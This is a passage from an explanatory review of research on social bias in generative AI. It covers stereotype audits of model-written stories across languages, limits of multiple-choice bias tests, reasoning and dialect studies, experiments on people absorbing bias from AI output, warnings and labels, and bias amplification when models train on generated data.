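The method produced 1,580 different associations. Many are harmless, such as the one between being over 65 and being retired. To separate these from stereotypes, Le Jeune and colleagues recruited 247 people in the UK, who each rated 50 pairs of traits on a five-point scale for whether the pair reinforced a harmful stereotype. About eight people rated each pair. The researchers called an association harmful if its median rating was 4 or more, and 15% met this test.

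Every model produced harmful associations, from 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash, alongside about 200 harmless ones. All 23 models placed non-binary characters in the arts unusually often, and all 23 gave manual workers little education. When the prompt asked for someone in business, finance or law, 12 models made the character Jewish unusually often. Only three models linked women with administrative jobs strongly enough to pass the threshold, perhaps partly because it is so strict for common traits.

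The raters also judged whether each association was common in real life. They thought so for 26 of the 50 associations they rated most harmful, including the one between low income and little education. For these 26, a developer faces the same choice of baseline as with pictures of chief executives.

With only eight raters per pair, individual verdicts can be odd. The panel put the link between city life and having no children among the five most harmful associations, and rated a link between childhood and homelessness as benign. The total of 20 to 45 per model is more reliable than any one label. But it reflects British opinion, because all the raters lived in the UK and about 90% were white. They may have missed stereotypes that readers in India or Egypt would recognise, so Le Jeune and colleagues treat their counts as minimums, particularly outside English.

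Different companies' models often shared the same stereotypes. Le Jeune and colleagues give two figures, a fifth and a quarter, for the share of harmful associations that appeared in at least half of the models. They suggest that overlapping training data and similar tuning methods are the cause. This is plausible, but they did not test it. The same three programs labelled every story, so a consistent labelling error would also look like agreement between models.

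### Language, capability and instructions

The language of the prompt strongly affected which stereotypes appeared. Roughly half the time, when a model produced a harmful association, it did so in no more than two of the ten languages. English stories tended to show Latin American immigrants as poorly educated. The link between rural life and illiteracy appeared almost only in languages that the models associated with developing countries. A few associations appeared in all ten languages, among them the links between administrative work and women and between conservative views and retirement. (The second concerns how models portray conservatives, whereas disputes about political slant are mostly about the opinions in a model's answers.)

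One reason is that the language changes whom the models write about. When the prompt didn't specify a character's origin, the character was South Asian in 84% of the Hindi stories that gave an origin, and Latin American in 80% of the Portuguese ones. Origins this common could not reach a lift of 2, so Le Jeune and colleagues dropped the threshold when comparing languages. They found that models generally produced more harmful associations about a group in languages where that group is a minority. Stories in French, Italian and Dutch had similar stereotypes, although Dutch is a Germanic language and the other two are Romance languages, which suggests that the similarity comes from shared culture rather than grammar.

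*The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026) supports part of this with a different method. For many models, stereotypes about people from particular regions differed in strength between English and other languages, while gender stereotypes varied less. A company that tests only in English could therefore get a fair idea of a model's gender bias but miss much of its regional bias.

Larger models did no better than smaller ones, with a median of 34 harmful associations for small models, 30 for medium ones and 33 for large ones. Le Jeune and colleagues also compared the counts with each model's Elo rating, a score based on people's votes between pairs of anonymous answers. Models with higher ratings had somewhat more harmful associations, with a correlation of 0.48 across 21 models. Higher-rated models may have followed the instruction to include personal details more fully, which would give the software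 more traits to connect. Differences between companies could also explain the correlation, since Google's models had 35 to 45 harmful associations each and OpenAI's had 22 to 33.

The researchers then repeated the test on 3,555 prompts with an added instruction. Asking for "a focus on fairness and objectivity" left the number of harmful associations unchanged at 94. Telling the models not to rely on stereotypes reduced it to 81. That drop was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the drop in all associations, from 393 to 327, was. Telling models to avoid stereotypes probably helps a little, but most of the stereotypes remain.

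### Why models pass bias tests and still write stereotypes

Many bias tests are multiple choice. In BBQ, a widely used one, a typical question might describe a young man and an old man trying to order a taxi on a phone, and ask which was struggling. If the answer isn't in the text, the right choice is that nobody can tell. Le Jeune and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 scores 99.7% on BBQ but produced 38 harmful associations in their own test, the most of the three Anthropic models they tested.

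BBQ offers "cannot tell" as an answer, but a story usually has no equivalent, because its author has to decide who the character is. Two studies from October 2026 suggest that models fall back on stereotypes when the text leaves something open. *BanglaBBQ* (2026), which adapts the test to Bangladesh, found that commercial models answered well whenever the text settled the question, even if the answer went against a stereotype. When the text did not settle it, they tended to name the stereotyped person.

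*Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (2026) tested language models on sentences in which grammar alone determines which of two workers a pronoun refers to. When the researchers added mistakes typical of language learners, the models' accuracy fell mainly on sentences whose correct answer contradicted a stereotype. A request for a story constrains a model's output far less than either test does.

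A model that does well on BBQ may not even do well on other multiple-choice questions. The small open model Qwen3-8B had a bias score of 0.293 on *BanglaBBQ*'s newly written questions and 0.106 on those adapted from BBQ. The two sets cover different subjects, so they are only roughly comparable, but the gap fits the idea that an established test misses local stereotypes.

The tests also score one answer at a time. A single story about a female secretary contains no error, so a rater has no reason to mark it down. The skew appears only across hundreds of stories. Users can share a screenshot of one bad answer, like the answers about nationality that drew complaints about Google's AI, but no single user sees this kind of skew.

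Developers may also have corrected the cases that researchers test most. Finkley and colleagues chose animals because they assumed companies had already worked on stories about doctors and flight attendants. They cite an earlier study in which ChatGPT's stories overrepresented women even in some typically male jobs. They did not test their six models on stories about human characters, so this explanation is a guess.

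Using a model to check its own stories would catch only some of the harmful associations. Le Jeune and colleagues had all 23 models rate the same associations as the human panel, and the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.62. The models rated gender stereotypes as slightly more harmful than people did, but rated those about education, employment and income as less harmful. These three traits also accounted for many of the harmful associations in the stories.

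### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which might help them detect and avoid stereotypes. The evidence comes from adaptations of the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words into categories as fast as they can. People are usually faster when the pairings fit a common association, such as men with careers and women with family.

In *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, Lee and Lai (2025) replaced reaction time, a common measure of implicit bias in people, with the number of tokens a model writes while reasoning. In one test, they told a model to sort men's names under "career" and women's under "family", or the reverse, and then gave it a name such as Steve. Four of the five models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, wrote more reasoning in most of the tests when the rule went against the stereotype. Claude 3.7 Sonnet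 showed the opposite pattern for race and gender, probably because its safety training led it to write objections to the stereotyped rule. Because the instructions fixed the answer, the extra tokens show that a pairing was unusual for the model, but not that its stories or decisions would be biased.

Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, measured the answers themselves. They gave models a list of words about careers and family and had them put a man's or a woman's name next to each. The score is

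bias = share of career words given to the man + share of family words given to the woman − 1

If a model gives the man five of seven career words and the woman five of seven family words, its score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. A score of 0 means no bias, and 1 means every word follows the stereotype. The table gives averages over 15 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health.

| Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
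|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The Claude result is stronger evidence than the OpenAI result, because Apsel and Jones switched reasoning on and off in the same Claude model but had to compare two different OpenAI models. They then tried words such as "restore" and "cause", which are neutral in themselves but usually appear near positive or negative words, respectively. Reasoning did not reduce the bias for these words. It seems to reduce bias only where a model has also learned to treat an association as a harmful stereotype.

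Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, found no significant benefit from step-by-step reasoning across ten models. Models with stronger associations made more discriminatory choices in medical decision tasks, which suggests that word tests can reveal a risk of allocative harm. Taken together, the results suggest that the effect of reasoning depends on how a company trained its model, although none of these experiments measured bias in stories.

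### Dialect

Research on dialect had already shown a gap between what models state openly about a group and what they associate with it. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann and co-authors (2024) gave language models matching texts in African American English and Standard American English and asked about the speakers. The models assigned speakers of African American English to less prestigious jobs and convicted them more often in hypothetical trials. When asked about Black people directly, the same models gave much more favourable answers. Training on human feedback had improved the open statements without removing the hidden associations.

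Newer models still react to dialect. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) tested seven models on Straattaal, a variety of Dutch that developed among young people in multi-ethnic cities. All seven linked it with names common among people with a migration background, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 were among those with the strongest links. Naming the dialect and the ethnic groups explicitly strengthened the links, whereas Hofmann and co-authors had found more favourable answers to explicit questions. Some of these links may reflect accurate knowledge of who speaks Straattaal, but they become harmful if a model also treats those speakers as less able or less trustworthy.

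### Temperature and preference tuning

A low temperature can enlarge a skew in stories, as in the earlier example of the chief executive. A temperature of T raises the odds between two words to the power 1/T. At a temperature of 0.5, the odds are squared, so a 60 to 40 split between "he" and "she" (odds of 1.5) becomes about 69 to 31 (odds of 2.25). The first pronoun usually settles the character's gender for the rest of the story, so this choice matters more than most.

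Temperature explains little of the skew in the animal stories. Finkley and colleagues varied it, from 0.75 to 1.25 for most models, and found no large change. Over that range, a 60 to 40 split at temperature 1 would become about 63 to 37 at the lowest setting and 58 to 42 at the highest. By comparison, the share of male animals differed by 25 points between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1.

Preference tuning can have a much larger effect. The standard method looks for the model with the highest average score from raters, minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. In the ideal case, the result is

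tuned p(story) ∝ original p(story) × e^(score / β)

where β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original model writes male heroes 60% of the time and raters score those stories very slightly higher. At a common setting of 0.1 for β, it is enough for raters to choose the male version 51% of the time. The odds then rise from 1.5 to about 2.25, the same 69 to 31 split as at a temperature of 0.5. Real training doesn't reach this ideal exactly, but the formula shows how a preference too small for any rater to notice can become a visible skew.

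In UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026), Walsh, one of the researchers, suggests that the animal stories reflect companies' use of neutral wording to avoid gender bias. Under the same formula, however, favouring neutral wording would not change the ratio of males to females. Suppose tuning started from the mix in the human survey, with 47% neutral, 40% male and 13% female animals, and tripled the weight of neutral wording. The new mix would be about 73%, 21% and 7%, still about three males for each female, whereas the six models wrote 19. To produce that ratio, tuning would also have to favour "he" over "she", or the original models would have to be far more skewed than people. The neutral share also fell from 57% in GPT-4o to 33% in GPT-5.1, which doesn't fit a growing preference for neutral wording.

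No experiment described here isolates the effect of preference tuning on stereotypes in stories. Finkley and colleagues suspect preference tuning because models from the same company behave so differently, but they acknowledge that training data or model design could also be responsible. Running the animal prompts on the published copies of OLMo 3 from each training stage would show when the female characters disappear.

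## Experiments on people who see biased output

Biased output can change what people believe, such as how common they think women are among financial managers, and what they decide, such as whom they shortlist for a job. It can also hurt members of the group it portrays, who may feel insulted or left out. The audits of images and stories examined only the output, so they did not measure these effects. To do so, researchers show biased output to one group of people, give a comparison group something else, and compare their answers. Nearly all such experiments have dealt with beliefs and decisions.

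### How people pick up a bias from a machine

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) begins with a task that has a correct answer. Participants saw 12 faces for half a second and judged whether they looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but the first 50 participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained an image-recognition network on these answers, which then classified 65% of new sets as "more sad".

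The network amplified the bias because its training answers were so noisy. People had judged only 63% of the sets correctly, so the network had little to learn from apart from their slight lean towards "sad". When Glickman and Sharot trained it on random answers, 53% of them "more sad", it answered "more sad" every time. This was the most accurate strategy available, since always giving the more common answer matches 53% of random labels, while reproducing the 53 to 47 mix would match only about 50%. When the labels were accurate and had the same small lean, the network's bias stayed at 3 points.

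A new group of 50 people then worked alongside the biased network for 300 trials. In each trial, they gave their own answer, saw the network's and could then switch. Glickman and Sharot were mainly interested in the first answer, given before people saw the network's. The share of "more sad" first answers rose from 49.9% beforehand to 61.4% in the last of six blocks of trials. Three more groups of 50 helped separate the effect of the answers from the effect of knowing their source. The last column of the table compares the average over all six blocks with the starting level.

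| Source of the answers | What participants believed | Switched when the answers disagreed | Rise in "more sad" first answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 32.7% | 6.4 points |
| AI | Another person | 16.8% | 3.9 points |
| People | AI | 31.8% | 2.5 points |
| People | Another person | 11.3% | 0.9 points (not significant) |

People switched answers far more readily when they believed the other answer came from an AI. The bias they learned depended more clearly on the answers themselves than on the label, which mattered mainly in later blocks. The network in the table was also more biased than the people who supplied the human answers. It chose "more sad" about 65% of the time, compared with about 55% for the people, which explains part of the difference between machine and human influence.

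In a second task, 120 people estimated what share of moving dots was travelling to the right. One algorithm overestimated the share by 25 percentage points on average. After working with it, people's own estimates were about 2 points higher than before. In a follow-up with 50 people who used only this algorithm, their estimates were 5 points too high. Working with an accurate algorithm cut people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two effects were equally large.

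### Generated pictures of financial managers

Neither task involved a social group, so Glickman and Sharot also tested pictures from Stable Diffusion. They asked it for photos of a financial manager, and 85% of the results showed white men. Men of any race make up only 44.3% of financial managers in the United States.

The 100 participants each completed 100 trials. In each trial, they saw six real faces, with one man and one woman from each of three groups (white, Asian and Black), and picked the person they thought was most likely to be a financial manager. One group then looked at the generated pictures, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, which is close to the average time people spend on an image on a phone. The control group looked at abstract patterns called fractals. Everyone then repeated the first task.

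Among people who saw the generated managers, the share of choices going to white men rose from 32.4% to 38.2%, only about a ninth of the way to the 85% share of white men in the pictures. In the control group, it fell from 28.4% to 27.3%. The two changes differ by about 7 points, with a margin of error from 1 to 13, and the standardised effect size was 0.46, usually considered moderate. A follow-up experiment with a slightly different task gave a similar result.

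This is the most direct evidence that generated pictures can change beliefs about who does a job, but it has gaps. The researchers told participants that the pictures showed financial managers and then asked the same question again, so some people may have guessed the experiment's purpose. No group saw a balanced set of managers, or ordinary photographs with the same share of white men, so stock photos might have had the same effect. Glickman and Sharot did not test how long the change lasts.

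### Errors that remain when the AI is gone

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested people after they stopped using an AI. Participants classified pictures of tissue with dark and light cells as positive or negative for an invented disease. A sample with more dark cells counted as positive for half of the participants and negative for the other half. A simulated AI gave correct advice on 50 of 60 samples and wrong advice on the ten with 40% dark and 60% light cells.

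In the first experiment, with 169 psychology students, those who had the AI's advice misclassified an average of 2.2 of these ten samples, compared with 0.7 for those without it. Two further experiments, with 199 and 197 people recruited online, had a second phase in which participants lost the AI's advice or, in one group, received it for the first time. The table gives error rates on the samples the AI got wrong.

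| Group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2: AI, then no AI | 35% | 18% |
| Experiment 2: no AI in either phase | 6% | 5% |
| Experiment 3: AI, then no AI | 37% | 33% |
| Experiment 3: no AI, then AI | 7% | 37% |

In Experiment 2, the AI raised the error rate by 29 points while it was giving advice and by 13 points afterwards, so a little under half of the effect remained. In Experiment 3, nearly all of the effect remained. The bias also spread to samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which the AI had never classified. In Experiment 3, people who had already used the AI put 3.7 out of five such samples in the category it wrongly favoured, while those who had not yet used it put 2.7 there.

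Participants in the last group followed the AI's bad advice even after they had practiced by classifying 40 samples on their own, with few mistakes. Noticing errors did not prevent the effect either, since 81% of the participants in Experiment 3 said they had detected mistakes in the advice.

Vicente and Matute describe the influence as long-term, but the second phase came straight after the first. They suggest that people made errors in the second phase because they had learned a new rule from the AI, or because they were slow to start examining the samples closely again. A new rule could last for weeks, while the slowness would probably wear off within a longer session. How far the result applies to stereotypes is also uncertain, because people have no prior views about coloured cells but have met many women and many managers before they see a generated picture of a manager.

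### Age and gender in web images

People absorb biases from ordinary web images too. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, found that online images and videos consistently show women as younger than men, although US census data show no clear age difference between working men and women. They then tested whether searching for such images affects beliefs.

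In the experiment, 459 participants from a nationally representative US sample each estimated the average age of people in 22 occupations. One group first searched Google Images for each occupation and uploaded a picture. The control group first searched for unrelated things, such as apples and guitars, and after estimating the ages also stated which gender was more common in each occupation.

Control participants estimated that workers were 2.15 years younger in jobs they thought were mostly female than in jobs they thought were mostly male. Among people who had uploaded pictures, the gap between female and male pictures was 0.84 years wider than in the control group. This difference is the best available measure of what the pictures added to existing beliefs. The article also reports a gap of 5.46 years between people who uploaded a picture of a woman and people who uploaded a picture of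 a man. But participants chose their own pictures, and someone who already thinks of a job as young and female may well pick a young woman.

The abstract also states that the searches amplified bias in hiring preferences, but the evidence is weaker. Control participants gave a higher ideal hiring age for occupations they considered male, and for those where the other group had uploaded more pictures of men. These are correlations across 54 occupations, and the hiring ages came from people who had seen no pictures of workers. The correlations suggest that the association between age and gender matters for hiring, but they are not evidence that the pictures changed anyone's preferences.

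The experiment is only indirect evidence about generated images because all the pictures were ordinary search results. Participants estimated the ages immediately after uploading their pictures, so it is also unknown how long the effect lasts. *Online images amplify gender bias*, an earlier study by some of the same researchers (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024), concluded that the growing use of images online makes gender bias worse, but it too is only indirect evidence about generated images.

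### Writing assistants with a slant

Generated text can also favour one side of a political question. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant set up to argue for one side, and others wrote without one. Another 500 people judged the opinions in the posts, and the writers answered a survey about their own views. According to Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, people with a slanted assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it, and significantly more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

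A slanted post is weak evidence that its writer's opinion changed, because a person in a hurry may accept a suggested sentence without agreeing with it. The survey is better evidence, though people may have answered it to match what they had just written.

A larger study led by Sterling Williams-Ceci at Cornell University addressed some of these doubts. It appeared first as *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* and then in *Science Advances* in March 2026. In its two experiments, 2,582 participants wrote about issues such as the death penalty, standardised tests in education and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the researchers had recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before the second experiment. Those who then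 wrote without the assistant did not change their opinions.

People who saw the slanted suggestions moved towards the assistant's position by about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, or an eighth of the scale's length, according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*. Scientific American reports that the shift also appeared in people who used none of the suggested text, so consistency with one's own writing cannot fully explain it. New information does not fully explain it either, because Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that the assistant's influence went beyond the arguments in its suggestions. Most participants did not notice the slant or its effect on them.

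This confirms the earlier result on more topics and with a better comparison. But in both studies the researchers deliberately biased the assistant, so neither measures the effect of an ordinary assistant with weaker or less consistent leanings. Measuring opinions weeks beforehand also does not show whether the new opinions lasted for weeks afterwards.

### Decisions about people

A changed decision can do allocative harm even if the decision-maker's beliefs stay the same. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people screened résumés for 16 high-status and low-status occupations. Names and affinity groups on the résumés indicated that candidates were white, Black, Hispanic or Asian. A simulated AI's recommendations had either no racial bias or a moderate or severe bias in favour of white or non-white candidates. A comparison group had no AI.

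Participants chose white and non-white candidates equally often without an AI or with an unbiased one, HR Dive reports. With a moderately biased AI, their choices matched its bias. When the bias was severe, they picked the candidates it favored about 90% of the time, according to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. The effect is far larger than the shift in beliefs about financial managers, and it occurred whether the AI favored white or non-white candidates.

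The task probably explains part of the size of the effect. Wilson and colleagues controlled the quality of the résumés, so the AI's recommendation could decide between equally qualified candidates, and participants could follow it without choosing a worse one. Their paper also doesn't describe the participants as recruiters. Professional recruiters might rely on the AI less, since they may know the job better and may have to defend their choices to colleagues, but they might rely on it more when they have hundreds of applications.

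The result matters because many employers use human review as their safeguard. HRD cites a survey in which 80% of organisations with AI hiring tools said they reject nobody without human review. In *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, an essay for Brookings, the researchers argue that rules requiring a human in the loop are not enough. The experiment supports this argument when candidates are about equally good, but it does not test whether reviewers would follow an AI's preference for a clearly weaker candidate.

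Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025), in *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, compared advice that follows gender stereotypes with advice that contradicts them. In four experiments, 782 people looked at strangers' faces and chose character traits that fitted their first impressions. They did this first alone, then with recommendations they believed came from an AI. The researchers gave each set of choices a bias score, based on other people's earlier ratings of how closely each trait fits the stereotype of a man or a woman.

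Participants were biased from the start. Stereotyped advice increased their bias, and advice that contradicted the stereotypes reversed it. In the first experiment, participants' bias after stereotyped advice was 37% as large as the bias in the advice. After contrary advice, their reversed bias was 21% as large. In a replication with 191 people, the figures were 46% and 29%. Allan and colleagues conclude that advice that challenges a stereotype spreads less well than advice that confirms it.

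Some or all of that difference may come from the calculation. The percentages include people's starting bias, which adds to the first figure and reduces the second. If this starting bias was about 8% as large as the bias in the advice, both kinds of advice moved people equally far, by 29 percentage points in the first experiment. Participants did resist contrary advice more when the face was a man's, but accepted it as readily as other advice when the face was a woman's. In the last two experiments, GPT-3.5 turned the traits into short written descriptions, which conveyed the contrary traits more persuasively than bare recommendations had. In all four experiments the advice was on the screen while people chose, so the results concern decisions made with an AI's help, not lasting beliefs.

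Guilbeault and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write nearly 40,000 résumés and then score them from 1 to 100. For the same occupations, it made applicants with female names 1.6 years younger than those with male names and gave them 0.9 fewer years of experience. Young women scored higher than young men, but scores rose with age by 0.04 points more per year for men than for women, or about 1.2 points more over 30 years. A difference of one point could matter if an employer interviewed only the top few of hundreds of applicants. This part of the study tested only the model, so it provides no evidence about what a recruiter would do with the scores.

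### Harm felt by the people portrayed

None of the experiments above asked members of the portrayed group how the output made them feel. There is very little evidence on this question, and the clearest result is null. In an online experiment summarised in the US National Science Foundation's public repository, participants wrote imaginary requests for promotion with an assistant that suggested either hesitant or self-assured wording. The style of the suggestions made no difference to how included participants felt, although the researchers had expected that people whose own style differed might feel alienated.

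People who felt included also felt more control over the writing and more ownership of it. This correlation was stronger among participants of minoritised genders, but it does not show that biased suggestions cause exclusion. A hesitant sentence is a much milder stimulus than a picture that caricatures someone's country or religion, so the null result is weak evidence about the effects of stereotyped portrayals.

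Biased output can disadvantage people without their noticing. Another experiment in the repository gave AI writing suggestions to 118 people from India and the United States. The suggestions saved Americans more effort than Indians and moved the Indian participants towards Western writing styles. Someone who welcomed the help might not notice this change. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) studies a related problem, in which a person's use of AI leads readers to misjudge them and their views.

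Researchers could measure felt harm directly by showing people generated pictures of their own group, with a balanced set for comparison, and recording their distress, sense of belonging or willingness to apply for a job. *StereoTales* came closest to this, but its raters judged harm in general rather than their own reactions.

### Whether warnings and labels help

Developers could add a warning far more easily than retrain a model. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute (2026) used their tissue samples again to test whether a warning would work. In an experiment with 175 participants, they told one group of students that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, told a second that 80% were correct, and gave a third no figure.

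| Information given | Errors with the AI | Errors after the AI was gone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 19% |
| "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |

The message that mentioned errors seemed to work better than the other, which contained the same information, but the difference could be due to chance. The only clear difference between groups was that people told "20% wrong" made fewer errors than uninformed people in the second half of the AI phase. After the AI was gone, the groups did not differ significantly, and the message did not stop people from carrying the bias over to ambiguous samples. Uninformed people estimated the AI's error rate at 22%, close to the true 17%, but still followed its mistakes.

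The second experiment, with 198 people, gave stronger support. A general warning that AI can be wrong or biased reduced the bias people acquired. A third experiment, with 243 people, added a group that worked without an AI. Warned participants still made more errors than this group, so the warning reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and others afterwards, but neither message significantly reduced the shift in their opinions. Unsung's *Their attitudes about the issues still shifted* quotes the researchers as saying that they modelled the messages on those in real AI products. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that "nothing helped". Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* reports that Williams-Ceci had expected the warnings to work because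 similar ones protect people against misinformation.

The difference probably depends on whether people can check the output after being warned. Someone who doubts an AI's diagnosis can look at the tissue again and see which colour dominates, but someone writing about the death penalty has no such check and may find the suggested argument reasonable even after learning that it is one-sided. A stereotyped picture seems closer to the second case, because a single image gives the viewer nothing to check. No experiment described here tested a warning on generated pictures of people.

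A label that only identifies the source may increase the content's influence. In Glickman and Sharot's face task, people who believed that an answer came from an AI were roughly two to three times as likely to adopt it. They may have assumed that a machine would be good at averaging faces, and might trust one less on a moral question. A label such as "AI-generated" does not identify the content as biased, and a rule that requires such a label should not count as protection against bias unless the label's effect has been tested.

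Training might help people make better decisions. University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) suggests that employers include tests of unconscious associations in hiring training. Aylin Caliskan, one of the researchers, cautions against placing the whole responsibility on users. The results with the accurate algorithm are consistent with this caution, since people's judgement improved when the output was right.

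### From the laboratory to society

These experiments are good evidence that biased output can influence people, but much weaker evidence of how much it does so in everyday life. The measured effects may be too small because exposure in the laboratory lasted only minutes, and the bias people learned from the sad-face network kept growing over 300 trials. They may also be too large, because participants focused on one skewed source and answered at once, whereas in everyday life people also see colleagues, news photographs and bank managers.

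How long the effect of biased output lasts matters less for decisions than for beliefs. A recruiter who uses a biased tool sees its recommendation every time, so even a brief effect can influence every shortlist. A picture of a financial manager in an advertisement matters only if the viewer's belief is still altered when they make a relevant choice, and no experiment here followed people long enough to test this. The hiring results are therefore more likely to carry over to real workplaces, even though the experiments used artificial choices between similar candidates.

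It is also unclear what generated content replaces. If an advertising agency swaps a skewed stock photo for an equally skewed generated one, its audience is no worse off. Older technology can also be very persuasive. In *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, Epstein (2022) found that biased answer boxes of the kind search engines display shifted people's stated voting preferences by as much as 38.6%, and that a single biased reply from a simulated voice assistant shifted them by more than 40%. The case that AI is a worse influence than people rests mainly on the face task, where the AI was also the more biased partner. A fair test would show people equally skewed pictures from a generator, a photo library and a human illustrator, with and without labels.

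The strongest argument for large effects is scale. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* points out that if many people use the same biased model, small individual shifts could move a whole population's opinion on a policy. A newspaper columnist also influences many readers, but they can see whose opinion it is. The shifts would add up, though, only if the models people use leaned the same way and the effect lasted or kept being renewed.

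Nobody has yet shown in population data that biased AI output changes beliefs about gender and work. Such an effect would be hard to detect, because generative AI spread through many countries at about the same time, while these beliefs were already changing for other reasons. Surveys would have to follow the same people for years and record what generated content they saw. Even then, people who use AI heavily differ from those who do not, so researchers would ideally also assign some users at random to a less biased version of the same product and question both groups months later.

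## Models trained on generated content

Biased output also reaches other models through their training data. Developers collect much of this data from the web, which holds a growing amount of generated material. Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023) point out in *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* that nobody can reliably tell this material from human work. If it is more skewed than the human material, the next model learns from more skewed data and may add some skew of its own, and its output then goes back onto the web. Unlike the feedback through human judgement in the face experiments, this loop would work even if no reader's beliefs changed.

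Researchers had already studied a related problem, model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on generated data lose rare content and eventually produce poor output. Bias can grow without collapse, and different remedies can work for each.

### A toy model of the loop

Suppose 60% of the engineers in human-made pictures are men. Each model sharpens the share p in its training data to

share of men in the output = p² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

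This squares the odds, as a temperature of 0.5 does in a language model. The first model is trained only on human-made pictures, 60% of which show men, so men make up 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16) = 69% of its output. Every later training set is half human-made pictures, still 60% men, and half pictures from the latest model. The second set is therefore about 65% men, the average of 60% and 69%. The last column shows what happens if later training sets contain only generated pictures.

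| Training set | Men in the data, half human | Men in the resulting output | Men in the data, all generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 69% | 60% |
| 2 | 65% | 77% | 69% |
| 3 | 68% | 82% | 84% |
| 4 | 71% | 86% | 96% |
| 5 | 73% | 88% | 99.8% |
| Eventually | 75% | 90% | 100% |

If half of each training set is human-made pictures, the share of men in the training set stops rising at 75%. A model trained on that set produces 90% men, which is what users see, and mixing its output equally with human-made pictures, which show 60% men, gives 75% again. With 90% human-made pictures in each training set, the output would settle at 71% men, only two points above the first model's, but with 10% it would settle above 99%.

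The training data also need a continuing supply of new human pictures. Suppose a developer keeps the original human set and each round adds only a generated set of the same size. The share of men in the data then reaches 75% after four rounds and 86% after ten, and continues towards 100%. Briesch and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem when they trained language models on logic expressions, whose correctness a program can check. The output stayed correct but became less varied, and fresh data slowed the loss of variety without stopping it.

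A model that reproduces the proportions in its training data without exaggerating them would stay at 60% on average. A group could still disappear by chance, but for a group this large that would take more than 1,000 rounds on average, even with only 1,000 generated pictures per round. Rare groups are much more likely to disappear this way. If one picture in 1,000 shows a member of some group, the next set of 1,000 has a 37% chance of showing none.

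### A limit on the drift

Taori and Hashimoto (2023), in *Data Feedback Loops*, proved a general limit for models that label or complete human-supplied examples:

total amplification ≤ δ × (m + k) / m

Here m is the number of new human examples per round, k is the number of generated ones, and δ (delta) is the largest possible difference in bias between a model's output and its training data. In the toy model, m equals k and δ is about 15 points, so the limit is 30 points. The output reaches that limit, at 90% compared with 60% in the human data. If m is zero, there is no limit.

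Taori and Hashimoto illustrate δ with pictures of female health workers who could be either doctors or nurses, 67% of which are labeled "nurse". A program that always picks the more likely label will label every new picture "nurse", which raises the share to 83% when there are as many new pictures as old ones. A program that draws labels at random in the learned proportions keeps the share at 67%, although it gets more individual labels wrong. In their experiments on toxic and repetitive text, random sampling was also much more stable than beam search, which looks for the most likely sequence of words.

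Image generators are often designed to make pictures more realistic at the cost of variety. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes mechanisms that do this in a summary of research on image loops, in which models train on generated images. Classifier-free guidance has the same effect. The model's size may matter too. In *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias*, Hakemi (2025) started deeper and shallower networks from the same noise. Where a shallow network drew a blond man, a rare combination in the training data, deeper ones drew a man with darker hair or a blond woman.

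### Language models trained on their own text

In *Bias Amplification* (2024), Wang, Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small, early language model, on 1,518 American news articles, split equally between left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. They had the model write a synthetic version of each article, trained the next model on those versions, and continued this way for ten rounds. A classifier judged 53.7% of the first model's articles to be right-leaning. That share peaked at 67.6% in the sixth round and then levelled off, while centrist articles stayed at about 35%, so left-leaning articles almost disappeared.

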